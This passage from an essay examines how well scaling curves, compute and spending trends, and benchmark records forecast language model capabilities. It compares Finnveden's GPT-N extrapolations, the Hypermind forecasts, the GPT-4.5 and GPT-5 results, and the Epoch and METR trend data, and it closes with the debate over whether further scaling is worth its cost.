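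Long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. When the researchers fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it. At large sizes, the forecast depends mostly on the estimated loss floor, E, which varied widely between samples. The ceiling in the NVIDIA example has the same problem. These experiments also concern loss, and they assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they are trained on the same text.

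As a test case, Lourie, Cho and colleagues examined where to put layer normalization, which had been a problem in the BERT studies. In models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, they found that the pre layout was easier to tune and scaled better. Their predictions for larger models depended on whether the two layouts have the same loss floor. If each has its own floor, the post layout eventually overtakes the pre layout, but if both have the same floor, the pre layout stays ahead.

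## From growing compute to forecasts of capability

A developer can use a scaling curve to estimate roughly what a model will score if it is trained with 100 times as much compute. The curve doesn't show when anyone will train such a model, how many parameters it will have, or whether the test will still be hard enough to be informative. A dated forecast therefore also depends on premise 4, that the resources for training larger models will keep growing, and on several assumptions that have little to do with size.

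### From a curve to a date

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. It also covers running models for customers, so it doesn't show how fast training runs are growing.

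How fast training compute has grown depends on which models we count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a growth rate of about fivefold a year for the largest training runs. But most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, because the largest runs didn't always produce the best models.

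Developers also have to split compute between parameters and training tokens. By the corrected DeepMind formula, five times the compute, split optimally, makes a model a little over twice as large and removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Forecasters often multiply the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result.

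The date of a forecast is very sensitive to these choices. Suppose a curve predicts that models will reach some score with 1,000 times today's effective compute:

| Growth in training compute | Algorithms | Years to 10-fold | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | No improvement | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 5-fold a year | Halving every 8 months | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 3-fold in 2.5 years | No improvement | 5.2 | 15.7 |
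| 3-fold in 2.5 years | Halving every 8 months | 1.6 | 4.7 |

The same curve puts the score anywhere from 2.6 to 15.7 years away, even if the curve is perfectly accurate. The table also leaves out reasoning training and the compute models use while answering, which have both raised scores a great deal since 2024.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, made an early attempt at such a forecast, using the scores of the eight GPT-3 models. Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the estimated best possible score. Finnveden then fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to these scores against the models' loss. Plotting them against size would have been misleading, because OpenAI had trained even the smallest model on 300 billion tokens, which made the small models unusually good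 for their size. Finnveden used OpenAI's scaling laws to work out how much compute each level of loss would take.

On this estimate, near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times as much compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought models would more likely than not reach them with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much compute, and expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring that cost down to perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion within a decade.

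Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, provided a test two years later. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden found that PaLM's average score was right on the trend. The model scored higher than predicted on SuperGLUE, as predicted on common sense and reading, and lower than predicted on trivia, pronoun questions and completing passages. A similar check of GPT-4 in 2023 covered only the four tests for which OpenAI had published scores. GPT-4 scored higher than predicted on school science questions, lower on two other tests, and about as predicted on HellaSwag and on average.

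This is a good record for such a simple method, though less good than it looks. The curves assumed no improvement in algorithms after GPT-3, so later models should have been above the trend. Finnveden also didn't rely much on the average, because the weights given to the tests were arbitrary. And Google had not published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden estimated it with OpenAI's scaling laws, which DeepMind had just corrected.

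That correction affected forecasts in opposite directions, depending on whether they started from performance or from size. DeepMind's result lowered estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss, because developers can split the compute better. But for one forecast in a draft report, Ajeya Cotra had estimated a model's parameter count from the human brain, then calculated the compute needed to train a model of that size. Under DeepMind's rule, a model that large needs many more tokens. Finnveden calculated that this raised the median estimate of the compute required about 300-fold.

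Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, measured how accurately compute predicts benchmark scores across several model families. When forecasting across a tenfold increase in compute, the typical error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points for single BIG-Bench tasks. Bhagia and colleagues had smaller errors over much larger increases in compute, but their models all came from one family and they chose tasks that suited the method.

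### Forecasts of MMLU and MATH

People have also used their judgment to forecast benchmark scores for specific dates, combining trends in compute with whatever else they knew. In August 2021, the forecasting platform Hypermind held a contest to predict the best scores that any AI system would have by the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

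| Test | Date of the score | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2023 (forecast from mid-2022) | 72.5% | 86.4% |

Both results for 2022 were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. When they made the forecast, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and they did not expect models to get half of the problems right until 2025.

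Knowing how much compute developers would use wouldn't have prevented either miss. Chinchilla held the MMLU record in 2022. Gopher, which took about the same compute to train, had scored only 3 points above the forecast, so most of the error came from Chinchilla's better split between parameters and tokens. The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva generated many solutions to each problem, working step by step, and gave the most common answer. A curve of accuracy against size for 2021 models contained no information about those methods.

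Some forecasts were too low, but the Metaculus crowd's July 2022 forecasts for June 2023 were well calibrated on both tests. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, and forecasters had put expert performance at about 90%, so a model could become much more capable after 2023 and gain only a few points. Long-term forecasts need a test that stays difficult, or a way to link easier tests to harder ones.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts based on compute with forecasts based on a model's release date. Forecasting from the date doesn't require knowing a model's size or compute, which companies often keep secret. But it combines every source of progress, so an accurate forecast from dates provides no evidence about how much larger models contribute.

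### The best scores for a given amount of compute

Models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores, depending on what their developers did afterwards. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimate what the best of them achieve instead of the average. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open-weight models and some 2,000 new ones. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores:

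attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ C)

where C is the compute used to pretrain the base model and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for hints. When they fit the curve, a score above it costs 49 times as much as a score the same distance below it. The curve therefore settles where about 2% of the models are above it. They prefer this to the highest score, which could come from a single freak result.

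For models with 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, the estimates are:

| Test | What it covers | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

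To test whether these limits change over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser degree on IFEval, too many new models scored above it. The MATH curve continued to shift upward among models released after March 2025, mainly those with the most compute.

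A compute budget gave a fairly stable estimate of the best available score on four of the six tests. The stability check was quite easy to pass, because the later periods were only three months long and the researchers checked the curve only over amounts of compute that both periods covered. A curve that passes may still fail for a model with ten times more compute than any in the sample. Compute also improved the calibration only modestly, with an average error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

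Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. This fits the evidence that knowledge depends heavily on total parameters, while better training can improve reasoning at a fixed size. However, newer 13-billion-parameter models also use more compute, since they usually train on far more text. Some of the rise on MATH could also come from leaked questions. The researchers found no clear sign that models had seen the newer AIME 2025 problems, but they used an older mathematics test as the baseline, so the check couldn't detect leaks from that older test.

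Base models trained with more compute often scored lower. After further training, the best scores rose much more consistently with compute. A developer who compares two base models may therefore conclude that the larger one is no better, even though it could score higher after further training.

### GPT-4.5: a larger model without reasoning training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, describing it as its largest model yet. It is the best-known case of a company enlarging pretraining without adding reasoning training. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) gives scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The last row of the table is from Epoch AI's capability index.

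| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| Capability index | 137.6 | 129.4 | 141.5 |

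GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row, by 24 points on factual questions and 27 on competition mathematics. These large gains don't suggest that bigger base models had stopped improving. But o3-mini scored far higher on mathematics and somewhat higher on the index overall, although it did much worse on factual questions. The factual results are what we would expect if parameters mainly add knowledge, while the mathematics results show that there are cheaper ways to improve reasoning than making the model bigger.

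Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. It also reported that OpenAI's technical paper called the model "not a frontier model" until OpenAI deleted the line hours later. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* treats the model as evidence that scaling will continue, but also that scaling pretraining alone wouldn't produce breakthroughs on the level of the reasoning models.

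GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150.0 on the index, 12 points above GPT-4.5, very likely with less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning training, which it estimates lets a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of reasoning training would perform as well as $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the older kind of training. The estimate is rough, based on limited data, and varies between benchmarks.

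A GPT-4.5-sized model might still have gained a lot from reasoning training. OpenAI predicted that larger base models would be a stronger foundation for it. According to Epoch, OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller because it lacked the time, data and compute for the experiments needed to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. GPT-4.5 also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had changed the data, the architecture and the optimization too. Still, a forecaster who assumed in 2024 that the best model of 2025 would have the most training compute would have been wrong.

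### Three current trends, and why none of them measures size

Forecasters now have several measures of progress that don't run out of room as quickly as MMLU did. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. A longer series from Epoch AI shows an acceleration from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. From Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June, the 14-point trend would have led to about 168. (Epoch had changed its statistical method a week before the newsletter, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable.)

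The cost of achieving a given score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). METR tracks the length of tasks that models can do, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* finds that, mostly on software tasks, the length at which models succeed half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

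None of these trends isolates the effect of parameter count. The companies whose models score highest mostly don't publish the size of those models. Successive models also differ in training text, reinforcement learning, and how long they reason. Falling costs can even come from smaller models, along with cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Success on METR's tasks also depends on software tools and on a model's ability to notice its own mistakes.

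Epoch's index does include some models of known size, which allows a rough comparison of size with other sources of progress:

| Comparison | Parameters | Index score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, smallest to middle | 8 to 70 billion | 115.4 to 125.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1, middle to largest | 70 to 405 billion | 125.5 to 129.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) to Llama 3.3 (December 2024) | 70 billion, unchanged | 113.6 to 127.4 | 13.9 |
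| DeepSeek-V3 to R1, its reasoning version | Unchanged | 133.1 to 139.7 | 6.6 |

Larger Llama 3.1 models score higher, and the gain per doubling of size shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.4, much as it did for NVIDIA's models in 2019. But Meta's 70-billion-parameter model gained about 14 points in 17 months at the same size, roughly as much as Llama 3.1 gains between 8 and 405 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, with 35 billion parameters, scored 145.0 in April 2026, well above the 671-billion-parameter R1 of January 2025. The margins of error are often several points in either direction, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

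These trends can still support a forecast. Extending the index line to the end of 2027 assumes that the combined causes will keep adding about 14 points a year. That may be reasonable, but it is different from saying that models will improve because they will be larger. The mixture of causes has also changed before. In 2025, Epoch AI noted an estimate that reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up with pretraining in eight months, and the whole compute budget would then have to grow at a comparable rate to sustain it. Epoch concluded that this growth rate couldn't last much more than a year. The record scores of November 2026 show no slowdown, though we can't tell from them how developers now divide their compute.

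### When a small gain in accuracy matters a lot

A gain from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on an ordinary benchmark. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that it can make a great difference on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate s is therefore

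H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

At high accuracy, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete. A tenfold increase in length each year, the pace METR found, would correspond to a 90% cut in errors per step each year. Scores on a single-step benchmark would improve less and less over the same period, since only one percentage point remains after 99%.

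The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. To test real models, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time.

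They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Larger models kept the total correct for significantly longer. The gains didn't appear to shrink with size, but each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law. Even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If its accuracy per step were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or less, far below its near-perfect accuracy on the first step.

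Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, so the formula's assumption of constant accuracy was wrong. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When the record was fully correct, larger models lost less accuracy over 100 turns, and models above 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record, the models made more mistakes of their own, and increasing their size didn't fix this. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't have this problem.

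Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. Its reasoning version, R1, could add more than 100, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176.

The experiment supports the idea that an average score can hide improvements in reliability, and that larger models are more reliable in ways the first step doesn't show. It is much weaker evidence about real work, where steps vary in difficulty and there may be several correct ways to proceed. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real agents can also go back and correct errors, so the formula underestimates how well they do on some jobs.

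### Are the gains worth the cost?

Raffel objects that scaling requires exponential investment. Training costs for leading models have been rising about fivefold a year, and leaked documents suggest that OpenAI's have reached roughly $10 billion. Raffel compares scaling to supersonic passenger aircraft, which were technically possible, but halving the time of a transatlantic flight wasn't worth the expense and noise. Today's airliners still resemble the Boeing 747 of the 1960s. Language models might similarly become good enough for most purposes, since someone who wants a taco recipe has little use for a model that can solve open problems in mathematics.

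The scaling laws partly support this objection. If errors per step fell only as fast as the avoidable loss in the corrected DeepMind formula, doubling the length of task that a model can complete would take about 49 times as much training compute. Compute growing fivefold a year would take about 2.4 years to increase that much. Sinha and colleagues' argument that small gains compound over long tasks shows why the improvement could be valuable, but not that it would take little compute.

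In reality METR found a doubling every 3.6 months. Errors per step may fall faster than loss does, or most of the improvement may come from reasoning training, better tools and self-correction. In either case, the cost of longer tasks has risen much less steeply than the calculation suggests. GPT-5 is a concrete example, as it outperformed GPT-4.5 with a cheaper final training run. (Epoch thinks that OpenAI's total costs for developing GPT-5 were probably higher, because of the experiments.)

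Another reply is that a level of performance gets cheaper quickly once somebody has reached it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell about 3-fold a year on AIME 2024 and 25-fold a year on another mathematics test. It also cites an Epoch analysis that found prices falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Epoch's newer figure of 13-fold is within that range. Epoch's best-known example is unusually favourable. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

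But cheaper access to last year's performance doesn't pay for the next, more expensive training run. It can even make that run harder to justify, since customers may settle for the cheap model. Raffel draws this conclusion from the eight-month halving and suggests that developers focus on shrinking models that are already good enough.

How many uses have reached that point is an empirical question. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee. Better models would still help with that kind of work, so developers have a reason to keep spending. The result also gives forecasters a reason for caution, because a model with a record score on an index built from benchmarks still couldn't do the job.
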